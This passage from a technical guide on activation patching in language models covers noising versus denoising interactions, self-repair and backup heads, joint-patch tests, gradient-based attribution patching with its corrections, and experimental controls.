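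Linear layers cannot create an interaction, but when they amplify the input to a curved layer, they can make a patch's effect depend much more on context. Suppose they multiply $z$ by $G$ to give $x$, and the readout is $x + x^2$. If $G$ is 0.1, restoring $m$ to its clean value adds 0.11 to the readout in the corrupted context and 0.13 in the clean one. If $G$ is 10, it adds 110 and 310, respectively.

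### Why noising and denoising give different answers

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures this dependence with the same four combinations. It divides the residual stream at the patched site into the component's output and its bypass, which is everything that reaches that point without passing through the component. Every component has a bypass because of the skip connection.

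Let the first subscript of $Y$ describe the bypass and the second the component, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The four runs are:

1. $Y_{11}$, the clean run.
2. $Y_{10}$, the clean run with the component's corrupted output inserted (noising).
3. $Y_{01}$, the corrupted run with the component's clean output inserted (denoising).
4. $Y_{00}$, the corrupted run.

The interaction is

$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

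Denoising measures $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$, the component's effect in the corrupted context. Noising measures $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$, its effect in the clean context. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{INT}.$$

For the readout $z^2$, the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, and the two effects are 3 and 1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because the bypass stays fixed at its corrupted value. But this effect also depends on context, since a different corrupted prompt could change it.

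### What makes an interaction large

Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the differences between the clean and corrupted values of the component's output and of its bypass. Let $\Psi$ be the readout as a function of the residual stream, and $z'$ the corrupted state. The function

$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)$$

gives the four runs when $s$ and $t$ are 0 or 1. The interaction is the component's effect at $t = 1$ minus its effect at $t = 0$:

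$$\text{INT} = [g(1,1) - g(0,1)] - [g(1,0) - g(0,0)].$$

Each bracket adds up the slope of $g$ in the $s$ direction, and the difference between the brackets adds up how that slope changes with $t$. The interaction is therefore the integral of a second derivative:

$$\text{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \delta_M^\top\,\nabla^2\Psi\;\delta_B\;ds\,dt.$$

The matrix $\nabla^2\Psi$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the readout and describes its curvature. Replacing it with its largest size over the parallelogram $P$ between the four states gives the bound

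$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\;\|\delta_B\|\;\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|.$$

For $z^2$, both differences are 1 and the second derivative is 2, so the bound equals the interaction exactly. A real network's maximum curvature is hard to compute, so the bound is more useful for showing what the interaction depends on than for estimating its size. The interaction is zero if the component, the bypass or the curvature contributes nothing. At a complete cut, for example, it is zero because no bypass remains. The same curvature also causes errors when a gradient is used to approximate a patch's effect.

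Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the role of distance by gradually moving the patched outputs of six attention heads from their clean values to their corrupted values. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as we would expect if the average curvature changed little.

They also tested 129 small transformers whose weights a compiler generated from known programs. In 99 of them, no component had an interaction as large as 0.00001. Researchers often use such models to evaluate patching methods, but good results on them may not carry over to trained models with much larger interactions.

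### How far the rankings diverge

The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects whether noising and denoising rank attention heads in the same order. These are the rank correlations in GPT-2 small:

| Task | Change to the prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
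| The same name task | Three unrelated names replace the original ones | 0.509 |

For the three-name version in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15. These correlations count every head equally, including the many that hardly affect the answer, so small changes among those heads can lower the correlation. But the disagreement also affects heads known to matter.

The name task uses sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, which the model should complete with the name that occurs only once. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 prompt pairs with three unrelated names, with each head's rank among all 144 in parentheses:

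| Head (layer and number) | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the remaining name | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L5H5 | Helps locate the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |

Inserting the clean output of L9H9 into the corrupted run (denoising) supplies the right name directly. Removing that output from the clean run (noising) does much less harm, because the rest of the network can still produce the answer, so noising alone would underrate L9H9. L8H6 shows the opposite pattern. It helps only if later heads have the right name to copy, and the corrupted prompt generally doesn't contain that name, so denoising alone would miss L8H6.

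### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers found such compensation before they described it as an interaction. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, replaced the outputs of all three name movers in GPT-2 small with averages that didn't contain the right name. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They identified eight "backup name movers" that contributed directly to the answer after this change. They guessed that the model had learned backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

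*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so the compensation does not require dropout. When a middle attention layer was disabled during factual recall, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, while late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less.

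*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended this work to single heads on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution to it. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct contribution.

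Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$. If removing a head changes the scale to $S'$ and the head's direct contribution by $\Delta D$, and no other component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution then lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because dividing by a slightly smaller scale enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

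### Opposition that was there before the patch

Self-repair can occur without an interaction. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit and a later component always subtracts 60 percent of that amount. Removing the head also removes the later subtraction of 0.3, so the logit falls by only 0.2. This counts as self-repair of 0.3, but the computation is linear and the head's total effect is 0.2 in every context. A patch correctly measures this total effect, which is smaller than the head's direct contribution of 0.5.

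The name task involves both backup heads and suppressing heads. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), when the name movers have already predicted a name, backup heads attend to it less, while suppressing heads attend to it more and lower its logit. Removing the name movers reverses both responses, so the backup heads raise the name's logit more and the suppressing heads lower it less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such opposition is already active before anyone removes a component. They asked four models to judge statements as true or false, and selected one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the signal. They then moved these neurons step by step from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite. The contributions of 68 of 81 later neurons and directions changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 opposed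 the signal. A backup that switched on only after a large loss would instead have a flat response at first, then a rising one.

This is good evidence for steady opposition in that task, although the responses were linear only within the normal range of the neurons' values and levelled off beyond it. In the name task, linear opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because it would make noising and denoising have the same effect for L9H9.

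In other models too, some of the repair comes from sources besides weakened suppression. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL repaired 0.97 logits of the damage after ten attention heads were removed. Components other than the suppressing ones supplied 0.51 logits of this repair by contributing more to the answer.

### Removing several components together

Adding up separate patch effects can badly mispredict what happens when a researcher patches several components at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the circuit for the name task. They replaced the heads' outputs with values from the three-name prompts:

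| Heads replaced | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads together | 3.68 |

The cross-interaction, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is about −2.5. Replacing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit heads are also replaced.

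Patching components separately can also underestimate their combined effect. On prompts where GPT-2 small must complete a year so that it is later than a given one, removing the second MLP (MLP1) lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the third (MLP2) lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each MLP can partly compensate when only the other is removed.

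The 2026 experiments also complicate the original account of backup heads. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, but the effects of three of those four barely changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs. The effect of a different backup head, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The suppressing head L10H7 changed more. Replacing its output normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but lowers it by 0.27 when the name movers' outputs have also been replaced. Some disagreement between the two studies is unsurprising, because they used different replacement values and Wang and colleagues selected the backup heads by their direct contributions rather than their total effects.

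A cross-interaction can arise without curvature. In the linear example above, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.2, and removing the component that opposes it raises the logit by 0.3. These separate effects add up to a rise of 0.1, but removing both lowers the logit by 0.2. The totals differ because removing the head already changes the opposing component's output. To test for curvature, a researcher has to control the outputs of both components.

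### What patching one site at a time can miss

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why even many single-site patches may not reveal an interaction. Suppose site A feeds site B, and their outputs are described by single numbers, $a$ and $b$. Both are 0 in the clean run, and the network computes $b = 0.5a$. Patching A also changes $b$, so the two numbers stay on the line $b = 0.5a$. Patching B leaves $a$ at 0. Single-site patches therefore reach only the lines $b = 0.5a$ and $a = 0$, however many values a researcher tries.

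Now consider two possible rules for the readout:

$$Y_1 = a + b, \qquad Y_2 = a + b + a(b - 0.5a).$$

The extra term in $Y_2$ is 0 on both lines. Setting $a$ to 2 makes $b$ equal to 1, and both rules give 3. Setting $b$ to 3 while $a$ stays at 0 also gives 3 under both rules. Patching both sites, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, gives 5 under the first rule and 9 under the second, so only the joint patch can distinguish the two rules.

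The problem gets worse with more sites. A general cubic formula for two sites has ten coefficients. With linear connections, single-site patches can determine seven independent combinations of them, which leaves three, or 30 percent, unresolved. With five sites, 71.4 percent are unresolved. Some nonlinear connections bend the line that B follows, so fewer interactions stay hidden. For the simplified softmax connection that Kadu and colleagues analyse, no polynomial interaction stays completely hidden.

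Kadu and colleagues then examined 185 runs from GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention-layer outputs. Real activations scattered around the lines, so single-site patches could in principle reveal every cubic interaction, though sometimes only weakly. For each run, they constructed the interaction that should be hardest to detect with single-site patches, like the extra term in $Y_2$. In 171 of the 185 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patches than under single-site patches.

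This result indicates how visible an interaction would be, but not whether the models contain one. Kadu and colleagues reduced each attention layer's output to a single number, reused prompts across many of the runs, and chose the analysis after inspecting the data.

### The four-point transport contrast

To find out whether the effect of B stays the same after A changes, a researcher can measure it in both contexts. Let $u$ and $v$ be replacement outputs for A and B, and let 0 stand for either site's clean output. The test needs four readouts:

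1. Run the clean prompt and record $Y(0,0)$.
2. Replace only B's output and record $Y(0,v)$. Subtracting the first readout gives B's ordinary patch effect.
3. Replace A's output, hold B at its clean output, and record $Y(u,0)$. An ordinary patch of A would let B recompute.
4. Replace both outputs and record $Y(u,v)$. Subtracting the third readout gives B's effect after A has changed.

The four-point transport contrast is the difference between the two effects of B:

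$$T(u,v) = [Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)] - [Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)].$$

Suppose the four readouts are 3.00, 2.50, 2.00 and 1.51 logits. B's effect is −0.50 before A changes and −0.49 afterwards, so the contrast is 0.01, or 2 percent of the original effect. If the contrast is 0 for every tested pair of outputs, changing A does not alter B's effect within that range. The formula resembles the interaction formula of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, but it applies to a change at one chosen site instead of the whole bypass.

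Kadu and colleagues applied the test to a known connection in GPT-2 small, from the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name to the name movers. They got 31 usable runs from 12 pairs of heads and 3 prompts, with 256 joint patches per run. In the median run, the root-mean-square contrast was 2.62 percent of the name mover's typical effect. A single-site result for the name mover would therefore usually remain accurate if the earlier head changed.

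They repeated the test on 24 new prompts, using criteria fixed in advance. The typical contrast was below 0.10 logits for all eight sentence templates, and below 1 percent of the range of the name mover's effects. The second criterion is stricter but still fairly generous, because that range was typically about 6.5 times the ordinary effect in the first experiment.

Individual patches could differ more from the average. The largest contrast within a run was typically 17.4 percent of the name mover's effect. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was also inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to rounding error.

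The test also leaves out the main way the earlier heads influence the name movers. The earlier heads normally change which name a name mover attends to, but the experiment blocked this route by fixing the name mover's output. The result shows that the rest of the network combines the two outputs almost additively. This is compatible with the large interactions in the earlier table, which included changes in attention and in the rest of the prompt. The name movers are also in the last three of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, so few nonlinear layers remain to create an interaction. A pair of early sites might behave differently.

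Single-site results could not have predicted these small contrasts reliably. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to the single-site patches and used it to predict the contrasts. The formula's typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

### When to run joint patches

A single patch is enough to measure what that patch did to one output. Researchers need joint patches before they add the effects of several components, apply a measured effect after another component has changed, or conclude that the network can do without a component.

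A simple first check is to run both noising and denoising, which takes only one more patched run per site. If the two effects differ greatly, the site's effect depends on context, and joint patches can help identify which other components are responsible. Similar effects do not rule out backup components, however. For example, the two effects of L10H2 differed by only 0.07, but its importance rose by 0.26 when the name movers were removed.

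The next step is to patch pairs of sites that seem to do the same job, or pairs in which one site feeds the other. If one site feeds the other, the transport contrast tests whether their outputs combine additively. An ordinary patch of the earlier site is also needed to include its influence on the later one.

Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical, since the 26 heads in the name-task circuit form 325 pairs but about 67 million sets. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The differences were small when they removed random sets or sets of heads with the same role. When they built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the difference most, they found a difference of 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the model's original score. A claim that a circuit is complete should therefore be tested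 with this kind of search as well as a sample of pairs.

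## When a gradient can stand in for a patch

Exact patching takes one forward pass per site, so testing every neuron at every token is impractical. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion neuron sites on a 1,024-token prompt, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates the effects at all sites using gradients from a single backward pass. The estimate is good when the readout responds almost linearly to the patch, even if later layers amplify the patch strongly.

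### One backward pass for every site

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the method:

1. Run the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the receiving prompt and save its activations.
3. Compute the gradient $w$ of the readout with respect to every activation in the receiving run.
4. At each site, multiply the gradient by the patch difference to get the estimate $w \cdot \delta$.

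Testing every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every token of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 exact patches. Attribution patching needs about as much compute as four forward passes, which makes it roughly 30,000 times faster.

For a patch to the residual stream after layer $l$, the gradient contains the Jacobians of all later layers:

$$w^\top = \nabla y(h_L)^\top J_{L-1} \cdots J_{l+1}\,J_l.$$

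The exact effect of a patch is $\bar w \cdot \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $\bar w$ is the gradient averaged along the line from the unpatched to the patched activation. Attribution patching instead uses $w$, the gradient at the start of that line, so its error is $(\bar w - w) \cdot \delta$. Errors arise when the Jacobians change along the line, as they do at the edge of an activation plateau, but not from high gain alone.

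### A saturating example

Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens. If the first token's attention score exceeds the second's by $s$, the softmax gives the first token a weight of

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

This function is steepest at $s = 0$, where its slope is 0.25, and almost flat when $s$ is far from 0. Let the readout be the weight itself, and let the patch change $s$:

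| Patch to $s$ | Exact change in weight | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| 5 to −5 | −0.987 | −0.066 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.493 | 1.250 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.269 | 1.573 |

The estimate is accurate for the small patch. When $s$ starts at 5, the head already attends almost entirely to the first token and the slope is only 0.0066, so the estimate misses 93 percent of the effect. The last two patches start where the function is steep and end where it is flat, which makes the estimates 2.5 and 5.9 times too large. A gradient estimate can therefore be too small at an important site or too large at an unimportant one.

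### Small pieces and whole states

Nanda found that attribution patching worked fairly well for small pieces of the network, such as the outputs of attention heads, and badly for whole residual-stream states. He proposed it as a way to generate hypotheses for researchers to test more rigorously.

Zhang and Wang (2026) later measured this difference in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Across four small models, the median error was 4 to 7 percent for head outputs. In the two models where they tested residual-stream states, it was 42 and 45 percent. Within an MLP, the error was about a third for neurons patched before their nonlinearity and 4 to 6 percent for neurons patched after it, because the later patch doesn't pass through the nonlinearity.

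Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, as in the patch from 5 to −5. To fix this for patches to a head's queries and keys, the vectors that determine its attention scores, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

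The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the readout directly and subtracts 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10 percent, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The proposed remedy, GradDrop, runs an extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −0.9, the component's estimate rises to 1.0. GradDrop makes such components harder to miss, but it doesn't measure their total effect. The improved method, AtP\*, combines GradDrop with the remedy for the first problem.

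### Splitting the error

Zhang and Wang separate the error into a part that they can calculate and a remainder. If $H$ is the Hessian of the readout at the unpatched activation, then

$$\text{exact effect} = w \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi.$$

The middle term is the effect of curvature at the starting point. The remainder $\Phi$ arises because the curvature changes along the path. Its size is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L_3$ bounds how quickly the Hessian can change. For short patches, the middle term accounts for most of the error.

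This curvature belongs to the whole network after the patch. Zhang and Wang compared it with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and that the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750 percent, which was worse than no correction.

They also define a reliability score, the size of the curvature term relative to the original estimate:

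$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|w \cdot \delta|}.$$

A score of 0.1 means that curvature changes the estimate by about 10 percent. At a score near 1, curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. In a test on Pythia-410M, 40 percent of components scored above 0.3, including 89 percent of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36 percent of the components above 0.3 had errors that large, so a high score doesn't confirm that an estimate is bad. The score was much more accurate when the test left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches or effects.

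### The Hessian correction and its overshoot

Adding the middle term corrects the estimate for curvature, and computing that term doesn't require building the Hessian. A researcher computes the gradient $w$, then differentiates $w \cdot \delta$ with respect to the activation while holding $\delta$ fixed. This gives the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, and the dot product of that with $\delta$ is $\delta^\top H\delta$. If the patch is too large for one correction, the researcher can divide it into $K$ steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

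Applied to the larger patches in the attention example, the two versions give:

| Patch to $s$ | Exact change | Reliability score | One correction | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to −5 | −0.987 | 4.9 | −0.394 | −1.013 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.493 | 0 | 1.250 | 0.506 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.269 | 1.8 | −1.335 | 0.220 |

In the last row, a single correction overshoots so far that the estimate has the wrong sign. The middle row shows that the score can miss an error. The gradient estimate there is 2.5 times too large, but the score is 0 because $\sigma$ has zero curvature at 0.

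Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads in five model families. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The name task uses sentences about John and Mary. Integrated gradients, in the last column, averages the gradient at several points along the path, ten in this test.

| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
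|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

A correction can change a gradient estimate substantially, as it did for L4H11, a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names. Its exact effect, 0.765, is the seventh largest, but the gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the head to 12th place. Its reliability score was 1.32, so a researcher using the score would have flagged it.

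Pythia-410M on the name task is a real case that resembles the example patch from 1 to 9. One correction more than doubled the error, and five steps brought the error slightly below its original level.

The large remaining errors in the last three rows are harder to explain. With enough steps, both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients should converge to the exact effect of a patch. On the factual prompts, both settled at almost the same wrong value. On the name task in Pythia-410M, increasing integrated gradients from 10 to 35 points left the error at about 18 percent. Steps this fine should have removed the error from ordinary curvature. The estimates may have measured something slightly different from the exact patches, or the readout may change very abruptly somewhere along the path.

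### What a correction costs

The reliability score contains the same term as the correction, so scoring every component takes as much computation as correcting every component once. Scoring saves computation only when the next step is something other than this single correction, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

Zhang and Wang describe obtaining the terms for all heads from one shared Hessian-vector product. For component $i$, a shared product gives

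$$\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

The sum contains interactions with the other components, which an exact patch of component $i$ alone would not include. These interactions can be much larger than the component's own curvature term. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compared the two in Qwen3-8B in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. With 32 heads, the combined size of a typical head's interaction terms was about 6 times that of its own curvature term, and with all 1,152 heads it was 77 times.

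Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each component avoids the interactions but can be slower than the patch it replaces. In one experiment, a product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches and the products did not. Integrated gradients has the same problem when it is run separately for each component, since ten points take ten forward and backward passes, while an exact patch takes one forward pass.

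The same group also compared the methods on the 14,336 neurons of an MLP layer in Gemma-2-9B, using the name task. They reported the total error as a share of the total size of the effects. They applied the Hessian correction and integrated gradients to only 256 neurons and kept the gradient estimates for the rest.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
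| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One Hessian correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147 |
| Exact patches plus a shared shift | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches for all neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. The best low-compute method used 256 exact patches, 64 of them on a representative sample of neurons. Zhang and colleagues shifted every unmeasured estimate by the median error in this sample, which helps because errors on one prompt often have the same sign. The sample has to be representative, because calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates nearly doubled the error compared with no shift.

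### Moving all components at once

Integrated gradients is practical for large sweeps when all components move together, because the same ten points cover the whole network. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version that moves the input embeddings gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Averaging the gradient along this path helps when the gradient is close to zero at the clean prompt. But each component's gradient depends on how far all the others have moved, so the average does not converge to the effect of patching that component alone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several methods that share the name, some of which move the inputs and others the internal activations. A paper that reports integrated gradients should therefore specify whether it moved inputs or activations, and which ones.

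### Relevance patching

Relevance patching uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching but changes the backward pass. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats some nonlinear parts of the network as constants, such as the scale that normalisation divides by. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a gate $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1, and relevance patching holds this gate fixed. At $x = -0.75$, GELU's slope is almost exactly 0, while the gate is 0.227. Patching $x$ from −0.75 to 1 raises the output by 1.01. The ordinary gradient predicts almost no change, while relevance patching predicts a rise of 0.40, which is still too low but large enough to reveal that the neuron has an effect.

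Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patches on the name task. Each cell gives the correlation with the exact effects, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
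| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The improvement for MLP outputs is large, but both methods give weak results on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Even where the correlation is high, the estimates could still all be too large or too small by the same factor. Zhang and Wang left relevance patching out of their comparison, so we can't tell from these results whether it is more accurate than the Hessian correction.

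Researchers have compared relevance patching and integrated gradients on a task where the model must match a verb to a singular or plural subject. They keep the highest-ranked components, replace the rest with their average values, and check whether the model still prefers the right verb form. In Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues found the two methods about equally good, using one backward pass for relevance patching and ten interpolation points for integrated gradients. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found relevance patching better in almost all settings, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. Their version of relevance patching holds attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect a patch has by changing where later heads attend.

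The choice between the two methods can change which components a study identifies. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' scores across five models and six tasks. The sets of components that the two methods selected for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. By comparison, the sets that integrated gradients selected for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Finding out which method's ranking is closer to the true effects requires exact patches.

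### From screening to exact patches

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so a researcher can patch all of them exactly and doesn't need gradients. The same applies to residual-stream states, which are few in number and have the least reliable estimates. For larger sweeps, such as thousands of neurons, a sensible order of work is:

1. **Screen.** Estimate every effect with attribution patching or relevance patching. For queries and keys, recompute the attention weights first.
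2. **Measure the error.** Patch a few dozen components exactly, chosen from across the whole range of estimates. If most errors have the same sign, add their median to the remaining estimates.
3. **Flag.** Compute reliability scores with shared Hessian-vector products over small groups of components, and flag scores above 0.3. Interactions make these scores rough. If separate products would cost more than exact patches, skip the scores and spend the time on patches.
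4. **Patch exactly.** Include the flagged components, those with the largest estimates, and any whose rank decides the conclusion, such as a head just below the cut-off for a circuit.
5. **Look for missed components.** Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the components that remain. A large effect means that the screen missed something, and smaller groups can narrow down where it is. Small effects across many different groups make a large missed component unlikely, although two components in one group can cancel.

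## Controls and repeat tests for a patching result

A patch can change the output for reasons unrelated to the mechanism under study, such as a bug, rounding error, or a disturbance that would have the same effect whatever its source. Four controls detect the most common faults. Researchers should run them in this order, because a bug found by either of the first two would make the results of the others meaningless.

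| Control | Expected result | Fault it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Write the receiving run's own activation back into it | No change beyond rounding | Activations saved from one place and written to another, or states left over from an earlier patch |
| Swap the states of all tokens after one layer | The source run's output | A patch that never takes effect, or a path that bypasses the patched sites |
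| Add a random difference of the same length as the real one | A much smaller effect than the real patch | An effect that any disturbance would cause |
| Insert an activation from an unrelated prompt | A smaller effect than the real patch | An effect that doesn't depend on what the source prompt was about |

### Checking the code

A patch that never takes effect passes the first control, because nothing should change in that control. The full swap reveals this bug, since the recovery score is 0 instead of 1. But a full swap patches every token, so it can't show whether the code patches the right one. To check that, a researcher can patch a single token and compare all the states with those of the unpatched run. If the model's tokens can't attend to later ones, nothing should change at tokens before the patched one or in layers before the patched layer.

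Some bugs appear only after several patches. In the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, each patch reused a cached state that earlier patches had modified. The corrected version starts a fresh forward pass for every patch. Repeating the first control at the end of a sweep can reveal this kind of bug.

### Random patches and unrelated sources

A random patch should match the length of the patch difference, not the length of the activation. If $\delta$ is the real patch difference and $u$ is a random direction of length 1, the control inserts

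$$h + \|\delta\|\,u.$$

Replacing the whole activation with random numbers of the usual size disturbs the network much more than the real patch does. If the source and receiving activations have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the real patch moves the activation by 0.45 times its length, while a random replacement typically moves it by 1.41 times its length.

Random directions usually have less effect than real activation differences of the same length, so a real patch can have more effect than a random one without carrying any relevant information. Patching in an activation from an unrelated prompt is a stricter control, because the model produces that activation itself.

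Tai (2026), in *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, compared several sources on school maths problems. The problems were ones that Llama-3-8B solved normally but got wrong after misleading text. In one task, the misleading text contained worked examples with wrong answers, and in the other it contained a distracting puzzle. Tai replaced one layer's state at the first generated token and counted how often the right answer returned:

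| Source of the inserted state | Wrong examples (30 problems) | Distracting puzzle (60 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem without the misleading text | 63% | 38% |
| Random numbers | 23% | 47% |
| Zeros | 37% | 33% |
| Same problem without the misleading text, but from an earlier layer | 10% | 57% |

With wrong examples, patching in the clean state did 40 percentage points better than patching in random numbers (95 percent interval 17 to 60). With the puzzle, the difference was −8 points (interval −22 to 5). The puzzle results are no evidence that the clean state restored the answer by supplying information about the problem. Disrupting the misled computation may have been enough.

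The random states had roughly the length of ordinary activations, so they probably moved the network much further than the clean states did. This makes the clean source's advantage in the first task more convincing. It also means we can't tell from the second task whether a random difference of the same length as the clean one would have worked equally well.

A further test on 20 puzzle problems suggests that real and random states have different effects. Inserting a state from one unrelated problem restored 40 percent of the answers, close to the 45 percent for the clean source, and did no harm when Tai applied it to prompts without the misleading text. Inserting random numbers restored 25 percent and made 35 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. Testing a patch on prompts that need no repair is a simple way to detect such damage.

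### Rounding error and the noise floor

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027, then 1, gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1, then 0.0027, gives 1, because each small number is lost to rounding when it is added separately.

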